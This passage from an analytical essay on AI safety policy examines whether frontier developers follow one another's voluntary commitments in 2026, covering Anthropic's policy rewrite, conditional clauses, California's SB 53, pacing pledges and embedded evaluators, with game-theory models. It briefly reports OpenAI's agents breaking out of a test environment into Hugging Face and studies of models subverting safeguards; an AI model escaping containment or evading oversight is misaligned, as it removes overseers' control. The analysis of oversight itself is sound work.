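In the earlier payoff formula, restraint always had some benefit, *b*. Anthropic argues that *b* is negative for a careful company that pauses alone, because the world ends up less safe. If so, nobody should want to be the unconditional adopter that starts a cascade. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. This may be true, but almost any developer could believe it about itself, and if they all did, none of them would pause.

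Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", which means it relaxed its pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do, before any of them had done it. This fits Bicchieri's view that people follow norms only while they expect enough others to, and a norm of pausing could therefore collapse without anyone having broken it.

Anthropic writes that its previous policy applied regardless of what other developers did, but a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. The February rewrite made this idea central to the policy.

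One reasonable defense of the change is that a promise a company would break under pressure is worth little, and rivals who relied on it would be worse off than if they had known the truth. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company also added new duties, including a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and, in some cases, an outside review of that report. It gave up the promise that would have been hardest to keep and took on several easier ones. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, assessed the main developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and recommended that Anthropic reverse changes made in version 3.0.

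Anthropic had published the first policy, so on the eight-company list it looks like the kind of adopter whose departure does the most damage. No obvious cascade followed. In April 2026, Google DeepMind published a revised framework that added lower capability levels at which it would start to act. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks by the summer, although it wrote that the frameworks have "weak teeth". The institute linked these updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so they are poor evidence that the voluntary norm would have survived on its own. Some of Anthropic's rivals had also made their promises depend on what others did, so they had less to take back.

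### Clauses about other developers

A conditional clause lets a company relax a commitment, or requires it to act on one, depending on what its rivals do. OpenAI added one in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

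Google DeepMind writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that some of its safeguards will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When deciding whether it can release a model, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. It may also accept security that matches what others apply to similar models.

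Meta's clause is less explicit. In the wording that METR quoted in December 2025, Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta's model might not count as uniquely enabling it. Meta has since updated its framework, so the wording may have changed.

Anthropic has three clauses in an appendix, and two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold concerns AI that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

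| Developer | When the clause applies | What follows | Threshold it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may relax its requirements, within limits | All rivals must hold back, since one can release it |
| Google DeepMind | Similar models elsewhere have few safeguards, or no better security | It may judge its own release or security acceptable | No number, but one similar model could be enough |
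| Meta (2025 wording) | A catastrophic attack is possible without its model | Its rule on stopping development may not apply | Implied at most, and possibly one rival |
| Anthropic, in the lead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | It delays as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | None, because no rival is close |
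| Anthropic, with careful rivals | All competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | It matches or exceeds their safeguards, and delays as needed until it does | All of them |
| Anthropic, when a rival does better | One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | One, if matching is affordable |

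A company that will hold back only if every rival does has the highest possible threshold. Suppose that eight companies all have this threshold, which is 7. If all eight hold back, the norm is stable, but it ends as soon as one of them stops. If none of them is holding back, no single company will start.

The clauses allow companies to lower their safeguards to around a less careful competitor's level, but not to give them up altogether. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 10, most companies are at 8, and a newcomer releases a similar model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could go down to just above 3 and Google DeepMind could accept security at 3, though both could also stay at 8. A second newcomer at 1 could bring them down again, so the least careful developer with a comparable model would determine how low the others may go.

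The threshold reading fits Anthropic's clauses only in part. Suppose four competitors are close to a highly capable model. If all four can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic has promised to match them and to delay if necessary. If only three can, or none can, it has made no promise to delay. If there are no close competitors, it has again promised to delay. The promises therefore leave out a tight race with at least one careless rival, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic does write that it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix leaves out.

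In the threshold models, a company adopts because others have, and being in the lead plays no part. Here Anthropic holds back because its lead keeps anyone from taking advantage of the delay. The lead also limits how long the delay can last, so a company three months ahead could wait less than three months before its promise expired.

All of these clauses also require a company to judge its rivals, and a rival's safeguards are much harder to observe than a treaty signature. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether its clauses apply and will have to use its best judgment. The ozone treaty's public entry rule avoided this problem because no country had to decide for itself whether enough others had joined. Two developers with clauses like Anthropic's could both go ahead, even if each was willing to match the other's restraint, because neither had strong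 evidence about the other.

Anthropic's clauses may now apply. On November 10, 2026, the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though METR agreed with the company that the models' catastrophic risk was low.

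In its filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. It would have trouble showing that it had the required kind of lead, because Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind. If "soon" covers a year, Anthropic may have to assess the safeguards of Chinese companies that have never set any red lines. Anthropic delayed training its next model that month, but presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety.

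### Keeping promises to the White House

The clauses describe what companies might do later, but an older set of voluntary commitments provides evidence of whether companies keep promises they have already made. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

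*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%.

| When the companies signed | Number of companies | Average score, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 70% |
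| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | Under 20% |

A threshold model would predict this pattern if early adopters were the most willing and later ones joined mainly because others had. But the first group also consisted largely of the biggest AI developers, which have more staff for this work and more reason to publish details about it. Several later signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not competing to build the most capable models, so some of the commitments were less relevant to their business. Apple was the only company in the last group, so its score is weak evidence about late adopters in general.

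The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, so some may do much more than they disclose. But outsiders, including rivals, can't tell these companies from negligent ones. A company that would protect its weights only if the others did would therefore have little basis for expecting them to.

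### What the law holds in place

Supporters of voluntary policies can reply that the policies were never meant to last on their own, and that companies tried out a practice which lawmakers then made compulsory. The wording of the laws supports this. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its most advanced models. The excerpts in METR's comparison show that the framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the central idea of the 2023 policies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

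New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Singer and Alasdair Phillips-Robins say it brings New York into line with California. If voluntary policies gave lawmakers a model to copy, the first adopters may have had a large effect even without persuading any rivals. The size of that effect is hard to know, because lawmakers could have found similar ideas in METR's work or in the rules for other dangerous industries.

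Under a law of this kind, a large developer in California can no longer drop its safety framework just because its rivals have dropped theirs, so developers are much less likely to stop publishing frameworks one after another. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but breaking the law would probably worry their investors and customers more than breaking a promise would.

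The law sets much weaker requirements for a framework's content. SB 53 does not specify which capabilities should make a company stop, or require it to stop at all. A developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the law did not prevent the most important reversal so far.

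A company's most ambitious promises may also be in a different document from the one that binds it. Anthropic says it addresses legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI published a separate document for SB 53 and the EU code in May 2026, and says its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, argues that the company's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on models it uses internally, as Zvi Mowshowitz relates in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, a company could comply with the law while withdrawing every promise that went beyond the law's requirements.

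Lawmakers can also weaken the minimum standards developers must meet. A leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an earlier federal proposal. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Some of that law, including SB 53, now prevents developers from withdrawing their safety frameworks altogether.

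## Who followed the first mover in the pacing pledges of 2026

SB 53 still leaves each company to decide whether to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing and promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Several rivals quickly endorsed the idea, and OpenAI made the same promise. The episode is the best recent test of whether a first mover in this industry brings others along, because the first move was public and the promise was specific enough to compare with what others later did.

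### A letter to the government

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. They wrote that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody could control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown or any action from their employers.

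That made the statement easy to sign, and senior people at competing companies signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

A public list of names is a good way to create the common knowledge that Chwe's model requires. But this list showed only that people at several companies wanted the tools, and none of them had to say how many rivals would have to slow down before their own company did. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he was right, no company had a threshold of zero for stopping, and a cascade could start only with a joint decision.

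### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the breakout had happened to it.

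Dario Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who would check whether the company kept to its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. According to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have".

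Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said "we will do the same" (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*). On Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and called for mechanisms "to make this more than just talk" (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*).

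Of the four, only Altman promised that his company would do something specific. The others praised a proposal, which is nearly free.

Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations tried to pin down what the promise meant. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they asked every frontier developer to meet at least five conditions:

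1. Evaluators are independent of the company, control what they write, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. The company admits several organizations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence, subject to time-limited redactions for a few purposes such as security and privacy.
4. The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
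5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The letter linked to posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Nadella, but to none from Meta. Meta did sign the next step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. By Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor who came once a year and read selected files could probably satisfy that wording. So the number of companies with some promise about evaluators rose from two to six, but the four new ones promised less than the first two.

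### What METR got at Anthropic

Anthropic carried out its promise on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the company's September commitment and the accord, and says it has started to give METR employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

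Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The evaluators may deserve some credit for that, because METR had published its own proposed terms the day before, and a company that has publicly promised to use evaluators needs at least one credible organization to accept.

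The arrangement's limits soon showed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason for a company that wants the industry to go slower, but without the evidence, rivals mostly have to rely on METR's word to judge how fast Anthropic is moving.

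### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI turned Altman's promise into a program two months later. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors.

Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire each have a limited task. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

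Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms in unusual detail. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and access to a handful of models. It takes no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

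| Condition in the evaluators' letter | METR at Anthropic | The four pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Several organizations | One with employee-like access, others with much less | Four, each with its own subject |
| Privileged employees' access | Close to that of internal risk teams, but no model architecture | Selected models, data and documents |
| Candid talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval |
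| Publication of findings and evidence | No veto, but redaction of most of the key evidence | Redactions, and for Transluce no results on internal models |

Neither company meets all the conditions, and OpenAI arguably does better on the number of organizations. But the gap in assessors' access is large. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz also pointed out a difference in purpose, since none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first duty Amodei gave to evaluators.

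The harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September post an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. The three are in a dispute with the company, but they had also seen the negotiations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.

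OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce expects a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. If that happens, the pilots will look like an ordinary first stage, but two things count against that reading. Altman promised employee-like access without calling it a distant goal, and OpenAI credited the program to the White House accord. According to Mowshowitz, it did not mention Altman's pledge, as would a company that wanted to be judged against the accord, the easier promise.

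Several people from Transluce and one from METR had signed the evaluators' letter in a personal capacity, yet both organizations accepted OpenAI's narrower terms. The organizations could reasonably think that some access is better than none and that they can report what OpenAI withholds. But if evaluators accept less from one developer, the next developer has little reason to offer more.

### When each company copies a little less

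A company can follow another by repeating its words, adopting its practice, or adopting a weaker practice under the same name. In September, Musk and Hassabis repeated Anthropic's words on evaluators. OpenAI went further, but so far its practice is weaker than Anthropic's.

Weak copying matters because it can repeat, with each company doing less than the one before. Suppose that Anthropic's access scores 8 out of 10 and that each new company gives 60% as much access as the previous one. OpenAI would then score 4.8, the next company 2.9 and the one after that 1.7. All four could say that they had embedded evaluators, and anyone counting adopters would see a norm spreading through the industry. Contributions in the public goods games fell through a similar process of partial copying.

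Scores would stop falling if each company copied Anthropic instead of its latest imitator. Three followers that each reached 60% of Anthropic's score would all score 4.8. Which company they copy probably depends on whom journalists, recruits and customers compare them with. That is why the evaluators' attempt to write down a minimum was useful, even though no company has met it yet.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

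The clearest evidence that Google, Meta and xAI followed is that they signed the accord. It is much less clear whether, or on what terms, they admit evaluators, and a company may let outsiders in without announcing it.

Google's releases did not obviously slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. The article quotes a post contrasting Google's apparent progress towards self-improving AI with Amodei's call for the government to stop it. But Hassabis had not promised to release less, and Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting model training or technical progress. Anthropic released new models too, one of them ten days after the September essay. A release in October mostly reflects training that began months before. When companies start training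 runs and how long they hold back finished models would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish this information.

No Chinese developer signed the accord, which was an agreement with the US government. Amodei's plan leaves China to negotiations between governments, and many of the pressures he relies on, such as American recruits' preference for a careful employer, would have less effect there. If Chinese developers count as part of the group, as they do when Amodei calculates how much of a lead he can give up, the share of adopters is lower than it appears from the American announcements.

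### Six weeks

On November 30, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

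Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

Unlike an endorsement, a delay sets back the company that makes it. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. The delay was also unconditional, at least for those weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. In the terms of the eight-company lists, Anthropic's threshold went from the highest possible to zero, but only for a short delay that Anthropic itself decides when to end.

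Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's delay means much, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors on October 26 that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and listed the delay among the risks to its business. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was between training runs and would have spent those weeks refining its latest models anyway. METR's staff inside the company might be able to check this, and Amodei had presented embedded evaluators as the way to verify pacing.

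Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

OpenAI held back training before Anthropic did, pausing work on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before its September release, after its agents had misbehaved. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, guessed that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay, and that Anthropic had also become less worried about Chinese companies catching up. If that is right, Anthropic lost less ground by waiting because a rival was already waiting, and it was partly following OpenAI even though it appeared to lead.

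### Why the dates cannot settle it

Altman replied to Amodei within hours, using Amodei's wording, and said he would do the same. The essay very likely influenced him, but it is much harder to say how much OpenAI's conduct over the following months depended on it.

The economist Charles Manski described the general difficulty in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and a reflection move together can't tell from the movements alone whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Likewise, people in a group may act alike because they influence one another, because they were already similar, or because the same thing happened to all of them.

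Suppose that two companies both increase their safety effort. Each adds *u* because of events that affect both, plus a fraction *β* of whatever the other adds. Each then adds *y* = *u* + *βy*, which works out to *u*/(1 − *β*). An observer who sees both companies add 10 points cannot choose between these explanations:

| Effect of shared events, *u* | Fraction copied from the rival, *β* | What each company adds |
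|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10 |

In the first row, the companies ignore each other. In the last row, shared events account for only a fifth of the change, and if one company had stood still, the other would have added 2 points instead of 10. The order in which they move is limited evidence that one influenced the other, because one may react faster to the same news or act on what it expects its rival to do.

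Many events affected several of the companies at once. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for his proposal, so an accident at OpenAI helped cause Anthropic's pledge. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives". The US government had set up a voluntary security review for new models in August. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit probably came too late to shape contracts that took weeks to negotiate, but the pressure behind it had been building since the summer.

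The men who replied in September already had views of their own. Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023. Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and wrote in his reply that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. Hassabis connected the essay to DeepMind's recent call for an industry standards body. OpenAI had also let in outside investigators before the essay. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on-site after the Hugging Face attack.

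The essay therefore probably didn't change many minds about pacing, but it may have helped people who already agreed to say so on the same day, roughly as Kuran and Chwe would predict. Its effect on the promise about evaluators looks larger. Altman used Amodei's phrase, "employee-like access", which was a stronger commitment than anything the accord later required. The promise also had some effect inside OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, another of the fired researchers, says that when he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, he asked his colleagues why they were having the conversation when Altman had already committed to employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer, and OpenAI signed the narrower terms anyway.

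### Evidence that could separate influence from shared causes

OpenAI's plans from before September 12 would be the most direct evidence of Anthropic's influence. If OpenAI was already negotiating with the same four organizations on similar terms, Anthropic's influence on the practice was small. If its plans went no further than the Hugging Face investigation, the influence was probably larger. The California lawsuit might eventually make public some of the documents showing those plans.

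Comparing companies that had different reasons to act would also help. If the accidents were the main cause, companies with serious incidents should have opened up the most, whatever their relation to Anthropic. If Anthropic's influence was the main cause, its closest competitors for researchers should have opened up the most. OpenAI's case doesn't help separate the two explanations, because it ranks near the top on both counts.

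The November measures may give a cleaner test, because Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Fourteen days is also an arbitrary length, so if another developer adopts a 14-day wait before Congress acts, shared events will not easily explain the match. If several companies announce waits of different lengths after a new accident, that would be little evidence that they were following Anthropic. If nobody follows, that would suggest that rivals copied the September promise because it required little of them or because the pressure that autumn was unusual.

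### Self-interest and self-regulation

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that the company's proposals all benefit it, and that it can revise them whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's changes to its safety policy in February make the second point hard to dismiss. People in the industry, including the investor David Sacks, also questioned Amodei's motives. The followers had interests too. Musk, for example, sells data-center capacity to Anthropic.

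A commitment can be worthwhile even if it serves the company that makes it. A norm that benefits the company that starts it can survive with less sacrifice, though rivals may be quicker to dismiss it as Anthropic's branding.

Karpf's stronger argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Without such a requirement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He thinks evaluators who work next to Anthropic's employees for a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs makes the more practical objection that six people can't audit a frontier lab, given that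 large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

Amodei agrees with part of this. His September essay already called on governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He asked for mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following such a law. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, which a company seeking only the protection of a weak federal rule would be unlikely to want. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects from the other side that Amodei says nothing about who would control the regulators, and that such rules let established companies shut others out.

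A law would not remove the problem of weak copies. Mowshowitz strongly supports independent audits of risk reports, but doesn't know how to write a requirement that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they decided to try.

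## How likely an early adopter is to be pivotal among a few AI developers

A company considering going first does not know its rivals' thresholds, but it can work out what its commitment would achieve under several guesses about them. Its pivotality is the number of other companies that eventually adopt if it commits early, minus the number that do if it doesn't. The company is pivotal if this difference is above zero.

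### Two ways to make no difference

The three invented lists of eight companies can serve as the guesses, each with a one-in-three chance. Every list includes a company with a threshold of 3. Suppose this company commits early, whatever the others do.

| List | Others that adopt if it commits early | Others that adopt if it doesn't | Pivotality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 7 | 1 | 6 |
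| Wide gap | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The company has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal. If it is pivotal, its early commitment brings in six others. Otherwise it brings in nobody, so the average is two. In the unbroken list, the commitment is unnecessary because the others would have adopted anyway. In the wide-gap list, it is insufficient, and the company is left with one other adopter.

An early adopter loses much less when its commitment is unnecessary than when it is insufficient, because a company that ends up with fewer fellow adopters than its threshold loses by committing. In the payoff formula with a benefit of 1, a penalty of 1 and no prize for racing, a company with a cost of 4 gets *n* − 3 if it restrains along with *n* others. A company that stays out gets 0, because the benefit and the penalty cancel. By committing, the early adopter gets 4 instead of 0 in the narrow-gap list and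 −2 instead of 0 in the wide-gap list. In the unbroken list, it gets 4 whether or not it commits early.

If the three outcomes are equally likely, the early adopter's average gain is (0 + 4 − 2)/3, or about 0.67, so committing is worthwhile. These numbers are illustrative, and different odds could change that conclusion.

| Odds of unbroken, narrow gap, wide gap | Chance of being pivotal | Others brought in on average | Company's own average gain |
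|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% | 2 | +0.67 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 20% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 10% | 0.6 | −1.2 |

In the two middle rows the company is equally likely to be pivotal, but it should commit in only one of them because it ends up nearly alone more often in the other. With these payoffs, committing is the better choice whenever the narrow gap is more than half as likely as the wide gap.

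The company also has to wait before it benefits overall. In the narrow-gap list, its payoff is −2 in the first round, when there is one other adopter, and 0 in the second, when there are three. The remaining companies then adopt one at a time, and its cumulative payoff turns positive only in the fourth round. If companies revise their safety policies once a year, this takes four years, and the board that approved the commitment may have changed by then.

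### Leaders and laggards

The companies in these lists differ only in their thresholds, but real developers also differ in how much their restraint matters to their rivals. Suppose the others count the leading developer as two companies, because its restraint removes much of their reason to hurry. Suppose also that the leader has the most to lose, with a cost of 8 and therefore a threshold of 7.

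| | Company with threshold 3 | Leader with threshold 7, counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Brought in, unbroken list | 0 | 0 |
| Brought in, narrow gap | 6 | 6 |
| Brought in, wide gap | 0 | 5 |
| Chance of being pivotal | 33% | 67% |
| Company's own average gain | +0.67 | −0.33 |

In the wide-gap list, the leader and the unconditional adopter together count as three adopters. That is enough for the two companies with threshold 3 to adopt, and soon every company has adopted except the one that never does. But the leader wanted seven fellow adopters and has six, so it loses slightly by its own estimate. It is twice as likely as the smaller company to be pivotal but has less reason to commit.

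The leading developers have a lot at stake. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading labs could slow down at any time. They list competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and note that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for what might be record public offerings. OpenAI said it was holding off on its offering for the year while it worked on safety. Anthropic went ahead with its own and raised $81.3 billion, so it now answers to many more shareholders.

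Since so much depends on which company commits, the 25% from the naming experiment is little help here.

### What rivals can do besides follow

In the lists, a company either adopts the whole commitment or does nothing, but a real follower may copy only the easiest part. If six followers each adopt a third of what the leader does, the leader has brought in the equivalent of two companies instead of six, and its average over the three lists falls from 2 to about 0.67.

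The exchange of November 30 is a recent example. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had delayed its next large training run and moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits may be a good idea, but OpenAI gives up nothing today by proposing them, whereas matching the six-week delay or reassigning 100 people would have been a sacrifice.

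A rival may also speed up when a competitor holds back. A count of adopters misses this because the rival was never an adopter. The effect is easier to see in months of delay. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it waits six weeks, the world's most advanced model arrives six weeks later. If it waits five months, that model arrives only three months later, because the rival gets there first. A leader's unconditional delay therefore postpones the model even if nobody follows, but never by more than the length of its lead, and by less if the rival speeds up at the prospect of winning. A developer in second place that waits alone does not change the date.

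The early adopter might also have been replaceable. Others had proposed slowing down before Anthropic acted in September, as described below, so another developer might have gone first within a few months if Anthropic had not. If there was a 50% chance of that, an early adopter's average in the narrow-gap list falls from six to three, since any one company would have been enough.

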